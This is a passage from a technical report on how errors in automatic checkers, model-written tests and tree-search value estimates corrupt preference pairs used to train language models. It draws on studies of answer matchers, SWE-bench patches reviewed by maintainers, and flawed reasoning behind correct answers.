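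In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same tendency elsewhere. On general science questions, the share of right answers that rule-based checkers accepted fell to between 35 and 58 per cent. The survey also cites Xu and colleagues, who examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. Most of these correct responses differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation, like the "30 per cent" in response C.

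Which answers a checker accepts depends heavily on how the developer configures it. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xin tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were provably equal to the reference. One configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of them and another accepted 95.2 per cent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half. Xin also found a rare error in which a checker accepts a wrong answer. It accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerates a small relative difference.

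A checker that compares answers perfectly can still score them wrongly if the answer key is wrong. In another study the survey covers, Zhu and Kang deliberately built a set of wrong labels from a model's supposedly wrong answers, but 16.4 per cent of those answers were correct. Either the keys were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalence. A wrong key does more damage than an unrecognised notation, because the checker then rejects every correct answer to that prompt and accepts one particular wrong answer.

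### Test suites mostly accept wrong programs

For programs, the checker is usually a set of tests, each with an input and the output it should produce. A program passes if it gets every output right, so a bug that none of the inputs triggers goes unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates dropped by up to 19.3 to 28.9 per cent when Liu and colleagues expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi also describe Zhang's study of another benchmark, MBPP. Its original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a base model's programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong. Longer test suites also have mistakes, so not every disagreement is a false positive.

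In Rajan's audit, also in the survey, an attacker deliberately searched for known-incorrect patches that would pass the tests. With several attempts, the attacker found one for 28.5 per cent of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. This figure measures how many test suites a determined search can fool, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary rollout passes with an incorrect patch.

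Even a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts only valid proofs, does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found some statements so vacuous that proving them is meaningless, and others that are impossible to prove.

### Tests written by models err in either direction

If the existing tests are too weak, a developer can have a language model write more. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* for programming-contest problems that came with human submissions labelled correct or incorrect. The model wrote only small programs that generate test inputs, and the researchers ran human solutions to get the outputs. They kept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two solutions agreed on every output.

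Before filtering, the new tests cut the mean share of incorrect submissions that passed from 8.27 to 2.11 per cent on a sample of 257 problems, but they also cut the mean share of correct submissions that passed from 99.99 to 89.98 per cent. A correct submission can fail a new test because the input breaks the problem's rules, because the problem allows several right outputs and the test recognises only one, or because the submission contained a bug all along. Chambon and colleagues had no simple way to tell these cases apart, so they filtered at several levels. They discarded a correctness test if more than 20 per cent of the correct submissions timed out on it, or if more than 40 per cent crashed or gave a different output. They dropped the whole problem if more than a quarter of its correct submissions still failed, or if more than 5 per cent of its incorrect ones still passed.

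Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, went further by building tests without trusted solutions. A model proposed test inputs, and the most common output among the sampled programs became the expected output for each input. If the programs share a bug, the buggy output becomes the expected one, and any program without the bug fails the test. Jiao and colleagues checked the tests against one reference program per problem. When GPT-4o wrote the sampled programs, 82.4 per cent of the tests were valid, compared with 62.7 per cent in the first round when the 7-billion-parameter model in training wrote them.

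With tests of that quality, a developer cannot require a program to pass all of them. If each of ten tests is valid with probability 0.627 and their faults are independent, a correct program passes all ten less than 1 per cent of the time. Jiao and colleagues therefore used a program as the chosen response if it passed a minimum share of the tests and beat the other program by a set margin.

Training on these pairs still worked about as well as training on pairs from the dataset's own tests, scoring 17.4 per cent on the APPS programming benchmark against 16.9 per cent. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of tests, about ten per problem compared with the dataset's five. When they limited the synthetic tests to at most the original number, the score fell to 14.8 per cent, below the 15.4 per cent before preference training. The half-point advantage over real tests could easily be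 chance, but the drop with fewer tests is less likely to be.

Checking generated tests against a trusted solution can catch some bad ones. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote reference programs as several functions, had a model write tests for each function, and kept only the tests that the reference code passed. The remaining tests still often disagreed with the dataset's own. For one model, 1,428 of 6,573 sampled programs passed the dataset's tests but failed the tests for at least one function. In some of these cases, the dataset's tests probably missed a bug. In others, the function test may have used an input that never reaches the function in the full program, or two functions may have departed from the reference in ways that cancel out. The count does not show whether missed bugs or these other causes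 are more common.

Models that judge responses directly also vary in whether they more often accept wrong answers or refuse right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language-model checker accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and refused 16.2 per cent of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and refused 10.4 per cent of right ones. But another model in the survey accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and refused 39.2 per cent of right ones, and the LLM judge that Nechnech and colleagues tried reported too many functions as faulty. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on which family it belongs to.

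### How checker errors become pair errors

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ (the false positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability $b$ (the false negative rate). Each response is either correct or wrong and either accepted or rejected, so it falls into one of four cells.

| | Accepted | Refused |
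|---|---|---|
| Right | $p(1-b)$ | $pb$ |
| Wrong | $(1-p)a$ | $(1-p)(1-a)$ |

A pair takes its chosen response at random from the accepted column and its rejected response from the refused column. Let $w$ be the probability that the chosen response is wrong, and $v$ the probability that the rejected response is right:

$$w = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}, \qquad v = \frac{p\,b}{p\,b + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

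The pair is sound with probability $(1-w)(1-v)$ and flipped with probability $wv$. It is tied if both responses are wrong, which has probability $w(1-v)$, or if both are right, which has probability $(1-w)v$. For the eight answers about the red balls, $w$ is 1/3 and $v$ is 1/5, so one pair in fifteen is flipped.

With 5 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, the shares come out as follows.

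| True success rate | Sound | Tied, both wrong | Tied, both right | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.9% | 32.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 4.8% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 48.4% | 0.3% |

Ties come mostly from the checker's false positives on hard prompts and from its false negatives on easy ones. At 10 per cent success, 1,000 responses contain 100 right and 900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 90 of the right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, so a third of the possible chosen responses are wrong. At 90 per cent success, it refuses 90 right responses and 95 wrong ones, so nearly half of the possible rejected responses are right.

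Flipped pairs are rare because each requires two errors. The ratio of flipped to sound pairs is $ab/\big((1-a)(1-b)\big)$, or 1 to 171 here, however hard the prompt is. The number of tied pairs per flipped pair varies with difficulty, but it has a minimum. The shares of the two kinds of tied pair have the same product as the sound and flipped shares, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. There are therefore at least $2\sqrt{171}$, or about 26, tied pairs for every flipped one at any success rate, and about 160 at a success rate of 90 per cent.

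Most of the damage to a set of pairs therefore comes from tied pairs, where neither response should be preferred. The model can learn from such a pair whatever difference made the checker accept one response and reject the other. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a checker that rejects percentages favours the fraction whenever one response gives the correct answer as a fraction and the other gives it as a percentage. These biases are narrower and often stranger than an annotator's preference for length or layout, though learning to write "3/10" instead of "30 per cent" does a model little harm.

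If a matcher never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 22 per cent of right ones, the worst figure in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the same formulas would give about 66 per cent tied pairs and no flipped pairs at 90 per cent success. So a checker can be right nearly every time it accepts an answer and still supply pairs that mostly teach the model notation.

The tests added by Chambon and colleagues appear to help more on hard problems than on easy ones. When a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, their rates imply that the new tests cut pairs with two wrong programs from about 43 to 17 per cent. When it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, pairs with two right programs rise from almost none to about 48 per cent. The second figure overstates the harm, since some of the newly failing submissions really had bugs and the filtering removed many bad tests. Both estimates also apply averages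 over human submissions to every problem and to a model's programs. Still, they suggest that a developer should add tests where the model mostly fails and be more careful about adding them where it mostly succeeds.

Prompts that the model never or always solves are worse still. If the model can never solve a problem, every accepted response is a false positive, and every pair is tied because both responses are wrong. With 30 samples and a 5 per cent false positive rate, the checker would accept at least one wrong response on 79 per cent of such problems. If the model always solves a problem, both responses in every pair are correct, and a 10 per cent false negative rate would produce these tied pairs on 96 per cent of such problems. A rule that takes ten pairs from every problem can then repeat a single mistaken score in all ten.

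### When errors come in clusters

The derivation assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether a response is right, and that an error on one response does not make an error on the next more likely. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state similar assumptions for their model of checker errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, but note that in practice errors can depend on content.

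In practice, errors do seem to cluster by prompt. Before the new tests, the median false positive rate in Chambon and colleagues' sample was 0.60 per cent, far below the mean of 8.27 per cent, because most problems had adequate tests but the tests for 43 of the 257 accepted more than a fifth of the incorrect submissions. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among the failures of rule-based checkers across eight rollouts for the same prompt (0 would mean no clustering and 1 complete clustering). They caution that the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of the clustering.

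The conclusion about ties can fail when false negatives cluster on particular prompts. If 90 per cent of sampled answers are right, as before, but the checker refuses every right answer on one prompt in ten and none on the others, the average false negative rate is still 10 per cent. On nine prompts out of ten, the refused answers are all wrong, so ties between two right answers disappear. On the remaining prompts, only a false positive can become the chosen response. Most of these prompts yield no pairs, but those that do yield mostly flipped pairs. With 30 samples per prompt and the same number of pairs from each prompt that yields any, about 98 per cent of all pairs are sound, 1.5 per cent are flipped and 0.7 per cent are tied.

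Complete clustering like this is an extreme case, although a wrong answer key produces exactly this pattern on the prompts it affects. Real sets of pairs presumably fall somewhere between the two calculations. A developer cannot work out where from the average error rates alone, and needs a sample of scored responses large enough to show whether the mistakes are concentrated on particular prompts.

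A checker's errors can also depend on the style of a response or the difficulty of a question. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that checked answers without a reference and rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent on the easiest. This pattern is fairly benign for pairs, because few sampled answers to hard problems are correct in the first place. A checker with the same average rate does far more harm if it rejects many correct answers to easy problems.

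### Re-checking refused answers

Answer matchers are nearly always right when they accept an answer but often wrong when they reject one, so an obvious fix is to send only the rejected answers to a second checker. Cai and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a rule-based checker first and then TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to recheck the answers it rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent.

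| Model | Before training | Rules only | Language-model judge only | Rules plus re-check | Re-check used to correct the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Counting the rescued answers as correct did worse than using the rules alone for three of the four models, and the gain for the fourth was well within the spread between runs. This is probably because the second checker also rescues wrong answers, but the experiment did not isolate that effect, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported TinyV's false positive rate.

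In the last column, the re-check is used only to estimate the false negative rate. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the refused answers to TinyV and scale up the number it accepts. Suppose a checker accepts 815 of 1,000 responses and refuses 185, of which 90 are right. If TinyV made no mistakes, re-checking a fifth of the refusals would find about 18 right answers, which implies 90 in all and a false negative rate of 90/905, or 9.9 per cent.

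The estimate $b$ then sets the weight of each response in the update, which is $b$ for an accepted response and $b - 1$ for a rejected one. With $b = 0.1$, a correct response gets +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 once, which averages zero. A wrong response, with 5 per cent false positives, averages −0.85. The update therefore pushes down wrong responses and gives correct ones no push on average, so its expected direction is the same as with perfect scores. Cai and colleagues also tried an artificial checker that broke their assumptions by rejecting 45 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 5 per cent in others. The smaller Qwen model scored 20.3 per cent before training, 17.6 after uncorrected training and 31.9 after corrected training.

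These weights apply to single responses, so they do not transfer directly to DPO, which uses only the pair. The re-check does transfer, and with pairs the developer can also discard any response on which the two checkers disagree, an option Cai and colleagues did not test. If the second checker had the error rates of the language-model checker on MATH-500 above, 33.6 and 16.2 per cent, and erred independently of the first, discarding the disputed responses at 90 per cent success would cut ties between two right answers from 48 to about 19 per cent. Moving them to the accepted set instead would remove just as many right answers from the refused set, but at 10 per cent success it would raise the share of wrong responses in the accepted set from 33 to 77 per cent.

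## Where a passed check and a human judgement disagree

Even an accurate checker leaves much of a response untested. A test suite does not measure how readable a program is, and in the opening example the answer matcher gives response D, with its faulty reasoning, the same score as A. A pass/fail checker never ranks one accepted response above another, so it cannot supply a pair that teaches the model to prefer A to D, though a person who reads both can. How much this matters depends on how often responses like D occur.

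### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In two studies from 2025, people read mathematical solutions whose final answers were right. Both studies call the flawed solutions "false positives", although the matcher was correct about their final answers.

For the first study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, asked annotators to check each solution step by step for leaps in the reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. The annotators could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer. One solution by Llama 3.1 70B to a competition problem describes what to calculate in seven headed steps, then gives the right answer without showing any calculation.

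On harder benchmarks, a larger share of the solutions with right answers had flaws that people found. These flawed solutions were also more common among general models than among models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of them than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Sampling up to 256 solutions per problem and using a reward model to pick the best did not fix this. GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting the flaws that people had found.

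The second study, *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and judged 152 of the 403 solutions with the right answer (38 per cent) to be flawed. The paper sorts 131 flawed solutions into six kinds.

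| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | tries *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declares a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | the right value appears after working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
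| Irrelevant error | finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Response D would count as a numerical coincidence rather than a miracle step. To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 per cent for problems where the model had produced a miracle step and 63 per cent for problems with other flaws. The pretraining data may have included the questions and answers, and the model may have written down a memorised answer when its derivation failed. The evidence is only a correlation, and some of these answers may be easier to guess. If this explanation is right, a pair whose chosen response contains a miracle step rewards the model for recalling an answer,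 which won't help it with a new problem.

Flaws were again more common on harder problems. The students also read solutions by a second model, and across both models they found flaws in 14 per cent of the solutions with right answers on MATH-500 and 53 per cent of those on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems.

That second model was trained with a reward for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small reward model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent, and miracle steps fell by 71 per cent. Both figures are based on Gemini's judgements.

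The students' own labels show a smaller change. They judged 153 of the second model's 457 right answers to be flawed, or 33 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the first. The change may be smaller partly because the second model wrote longer solutions with more irrelevant errors, which count as flaws but do less damage than a miracle step.

### A much lower estimate

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that seriously flawed reasoning behind right answers can be rare. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those 154 contained an error.

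In 22 of the 24, the answer did not depend on the error. Eight errors were in reasoning that the model abandoned or a step it later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that left the requested result unchanged. Only two solutions, or 1.3 per cent of those with the right answer, lacked a valid argument for it. One of them answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge makes a certain frequency go up or down. The model argued that an amplitude goes down. The frequency also goes down, so the answer was right.

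Some of the gap between 38 and 1.3 per cent comes from how the studies define a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim, even one in an abandoned line of thought, but not a missing proof or a plausible claim without support. Of the 131 cases Mang and colleagues sorted, 73 involved missing justification, namely neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations or unverified assumptions. Keeping only the coincidences and miracle steps, the closest match to the two physics failures, would reduce the 38 per cent to roughly 12. That is still about nine times the physics figure, so the definition can't explain the whole gap.

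Differences between the models probably explain much of the rest. Mang and colleagues studied a small model, while the physics solutions came from some of the strongest systems available at the time. Mang and colleagues also gave stronger models 32 problems on which every solution from the small model that reached the right answer had contained flaws. Annotators found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and in 12 of 25 by o4-mini, whose very terse working was hard to judge. The researchers chose these problems to provoke flaws, so the rates do not apply to ordinary problems, but they show a large difference between models.

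The tasks also differ, because Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and questions that needed only factual recall, which makes it harder to reach the right answer without an argument. Their count may also be somewhat low, because the people who set the final labels knew the reference answers, and knowing the answer can make it easier to overlook a subtle error in a solution that gets it right. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels.

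The source of the samples therefore matters a good deal for preference pairs. A right answer from a strong model is probably fair evidence of sound reasoning, but if the samples come from a small model working on hard problems, a large share of the chosen responses may contain flawed reasoning. These pairs still have some value, because only the chosen response has the right answer. Some flaws, such as a missing check that *x* is not zero, probably also do little harm.

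### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

The aspects of code that a check ignores often matter to the people who maintain the program. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic tests with human review of *patches* (proposed changes to existing software).

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, give or take 19 percentage points. The projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had written those tests. METR staff reviewed some of the patches and found none that a project could have merged without changes. The study had only 18 tasks, all from a set of large ones whose human-written patches changed more than 500 lines on average.

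The second study used smaller tasks and real maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR treats that figure as the highest acceptance rate to expect and divides the models' rates by it. The maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the test-passing patches before this adjustment, and about half after it.

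The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches: the patch did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. The first two are mostly checker mistakes, which better tests could catch. The third covers verbose code and departures from a project's standards, which tests of a program's behaviour cannot catch. Readability presumably belongs there too, but METR gives no separate figure for it.

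Models with nearly the same test results can differ in code quality. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 60, 61 and 63 passing patches in the study, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. These are good reasons for METR's caution, but they matter less to someone building preference pairs, who normally uses the samples without revision.

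The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. So on these tasks, failing the tests was good evidence against a patch, but passing them was much weaker evidence in its favour. The answer matchers described earlier have the opposite weakness, which is that they reject some correct answers.

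However, a maintainer who would refuse to merge a verbose patch that works would probably still prefer it to a tidy one that doesn't, so the label from the tests would be correct. When both patches pass, the tests provide no pair that favours a clean patch over a messy one. The pairs could also teach a habit that maintainers dislike, such as adding code for every conceivable case, if that habit makes a patch more likely to pass. METR did not measure whether this happens.

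### Which label better predicts the trained model

The studies so far compare verdicts on responses but do not examine the effect of training a model on those verdicts. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) come closer in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They built tests of reward models from both kinds of label to find out which test best predicts how good a language model will be after training on a given reward model's labels.

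The human test used 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of the voting site Chatbot Arena. The correctness test used five benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following. For each of 2,555 prompts, one model wrote 32 responses, and the benchmark's checker marked each as right or wrong. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10 per cent of the responses were right, partly to avoid lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

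The experiment then went as follows.

1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses. Its highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each of the nine sets of pairs with DPO.
4. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained models and three untouched ones without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

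A reward model's accuracy on the human comparisons predicted the votes better than its results on the correctness test did. For example, InternLM2-20B picked the right response in 63 per cent of correctness pairs, and the smaller InternLM2-7B did so in 60 per cent. But the model trained on InternLM2-20B's labels got an Arena score of 1173, slightly below the original Llama model's 1178, while the model trained on InternLM2-7B's labels got 1204.

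This evaluation was not neutral, because the outcome was a human vote on the same site that had supplied the human comparisons and most of the training prompts. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for the style of the responses, the human comparisons predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness test predicted them as well as before. Some of the human labels' advantage may therefore have come from labellers and voters sharing a taste in style.

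Nine trained models are also a very small sample. The paper's headline correlation between its tests and the votes is 0.77, but with nine data points the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.6 between the votes and average accuracy on the correctness test, which is well inside that interval. This is too little evidence to conclude that human labels are the better guide, even for a chatbot whose users will judge it by preference.

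The two kinds of label may also differ in how they relate to length. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably favours the longer response, picked the correct one in only 46 per cent of correctness pairs and 31 per cent of the programming pairs. Annotators often favour longer responses, as described earlier. Pairs from a checker could favour shorter ones, at least for code, if a model's wrong programs tend to be longer than its right ones.

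A more direct comparison would have both people and a checker label the same prompts and responses, then train the same model once on each set of labels. Frick and colleagues did not run this test, since they trained each of their models on a reward model's labels. The test would need at least two measures of success, because human votes would favour the model trained on human labels and a benchmark with an answer key would favour the one trained on the checker's labels.

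### What a reader can miss

When a person's judgement disagrees with a passed check, the person may be wrong, because people can read a whole response without checking each step. Wen and colleagues found that people with limited time accepted many wrong programs, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments often missed factual errors.

People also seem to agree least about what only they can judge. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators label the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was right, 86 per cent of the time on whether the solution contained an error, and 43 per cent of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. A program could have checked most of the final answers at almost no cost. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches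 that their own projects had once merged. They could not run the usual tests, and standards may have changed since, but a single maintainer's verdict still appears to be a noisy label.

The people in these studies were also unusually well equipped. Mang and colleagues paid their doctoral students 27.50 dollars an hour, let them use search engines and language models, and told them to discard any problem that was too hard for them. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers for a preference dataset normally has less time and often less training. Ordinary human comparison labels would therefore probably reflect only some of the flawed reasoning that these careful readers found.

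Responses D and F from the opening example show how each kind of label can fail. F doesn't account for the ball that has left the bag, but it looks like a proper probability calculation, and an annotator in a hurry might well prefer it to D, with its odd remark about three red balls and ten pairs. The matcher rejects F but accepts D. A developer who can pay for some human annotation might therefore run the matcher first and ask people to compare only the accepted responses, including A and D. The annotators would still need enough time to notice what is wrong with D.

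## Labelling the branches of a search

If the rejected response in a pair starts well but contains a mistake later on, training can make the good opening less likely too. Tree search avoids this by pairing two next steps that follow the same opening, but the program must then estimate how good an unfinished response is, usually from a few rollouts.

### From a tree to a set of pairs

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on such pairs. Each node in the search tree is an unfinished response, and each branch adds a step of at most 64 tokens. The search repeats three operations.

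1. Selection starts at the current opening and follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion adds new candidate steps there, written by the model, and carries on until a response is complete.
3. Backup takes the result back along the path and updates the value of every step on it.

At an opening $s$, selection picks the step $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + k\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

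$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the step's value, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the numbers of visits to the opening and to the step, and $k$ is a constant. $p(a \mid s)$ is the step's probability under the model, with a penalty for length. The second term favours steps with a high probability and few visits.

During expansion, the program gives each state a score $R$ with two parts. The outcome part is 1 for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an unfinished response. The other part is a self-evaluation, the probability that the same model assigns to "correct" when a prompt asks it about the response so far. The reward $r$ for a step is the change in $R$. Backup then sets

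$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the opening with the new step added, $V(s')$ is the average $Q$ of the steps that follow it, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

Suppose the opening "The first ball is red with probability 3/5" has a self-evaluation of 0.6. One branch multiplies by 2/4, with a self-evaluation of 0.7, and reaches the right answer with a self-evaluation of 0.8, so its final $R$ is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Without discounting, its $Q$ is (0.7 − 0.6) + (1.8 − 0.7) = 1.2. Another branch multiplies by 3/5, with a self-evaluation of 0.5, and reaches a wrong answer with a self-evaluation of 0.4. Its final $R$ is −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, and its $Q$ is (0.5 − 0.6) + (−0.6 − 0.5) = −1.2. Without discounting, the 0.7 and the 0.5 each cancel within their own sum, so the two values of $Q$ differ only because of the final states.

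When the search ends, the program picks one parent at each depth, preferring a parent with many visits spread unevenly over its children. The child with the highest $Q$ becomes the chosen step and the child with the lowest $Q$ becomes the rejected step, so a tree four steps deep gives four pairs. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model searches the next batch of problems.

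The step-level pairs raised accuracy from 75.9 to 80.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.9 to 32.2 per cent on MATH. With similar compute, pairs of whole responses reached 79.7 and 32.9 per cent, so the finer labels made little difference in mathematics. They helped much more on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, where step-level pairs reached 74.8 per cent and whole-response pairs reached 63.1 per cent.

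Better information about the right answer helped in mathematics. When Xie, Goyal and colleagues added the datasets' worked solutions to the search, the accuracy of the training signal rose from 81.2 to 97.9 per cent. The model reached 81.8 per cent on GSM8K and 34.7 per cent on MATH. With the solutions included, many chosen steps were presumably written by a person and the rejected ones by the model, as in some of Pang and colleagues' pairs.

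The self-evaluation also depends on the answer. Its AUC is the chance that a right solution gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. On MATH, the AUC was 76.6 per cent with an example answer in the prompt and 48.1 per cent without one. On GSM8K, removing the answer lowered it from 74.7 to 62.0 per cent. A model that often fails a problem apparently cannot tell which of its attempts are correct, so on hard problems nearly all the information in these labels comes from the answer key.

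Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, left self-evaluation out of the search. Their program looks one step ahead, records 1 for a right final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the response is still unfinished, and averages these results over all visits to a step. The average includes the zeros, even though they only mark outcomes that are not yet known. A correct branch one step from the end could return 1 on all four of its visits, for a value of 1, while a correct branch with more steps to go might return 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a value of 0.5. The rule can therefore favour steps that finish the response sooner, even when the alternatives also lead to the right answer.

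### Sampling error and the choice of extremes

The effect of a small number of rollouts on the labels is easier to see with plain Monte Carlo values. Suppose the model would succeed 60 per cent of the time from one step and 40 per cent of the time from its sibling. The table shows how often the estimated values rank the two steps correctly.

| Rollouts per step | Right order | Equal | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
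| 4 | 59.4% | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 16 | 83.5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

Readers can check the first row by counting the successes from the better step and the failures from the worse one. This gives eight trials, each with probability 0.6, and the better step ranks higher if more than four of these outcomes occur. If the program drops ties, the worse step is labelled as chosen in 23 per cent of the remaining pairs. With 16 rollouts per step, the figure is still 10 per cent. These figures exclude any mistakes the checker makes on the final answers.

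These are large numbers of rollouts for a tree search. Xie, Goyal and colleagues ran five iterations of the search for each step of a response, with five candidates for the first step and three for each later one, so each candidate received an average of one or two visits per round. Even so, the search took about two minutes per problem.

These random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but the table covers only cases where one step really is better, and often none is. Suppose that five candidate steps are equally good, each with a true value of 0.5, and each gets four rollouts. The rule that pairs the highest estimate with the lowest still produces a pair 99 per cent of the time, because all five estimates are rarely equal. On average, the chosen step has an estimated value of 0.78 and the rejected one 0.22. If two of the five steps were picked at random instead, they would tie 27 per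 cent of the time, and the gap between their estimates would usually be smaller.

Using more rollouts does not prevent these pairs. With 16 per step, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks from 0.56 to about 0.29, but all five estimates are even less likely to be identical. A developer who looks only at which step has the higher value would not notice the problem.

Equally good siblings may be common. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3.17 million reasoning steps about images, where all 16 rollouts failed for only 3.57 per cent of steps. The steps in the dataset came from complete responses, and a search that deliberately tries unlikely steps would probably find more bad ones. Still, much of any solution is routine, and a rule that takes one pair from every depth also takes pairs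 from the routine parts.

### Why visits are poor evidence

Xie, Goyal and colleagues knew that their labels were noisy and tried to allow for it by using the visit counts. With $m$ for the implicit margin and $N_c$ and $N_r$ for the visits to the chosen and the rejected step, their loss for a pair is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{N_c/N_r + 1}$$

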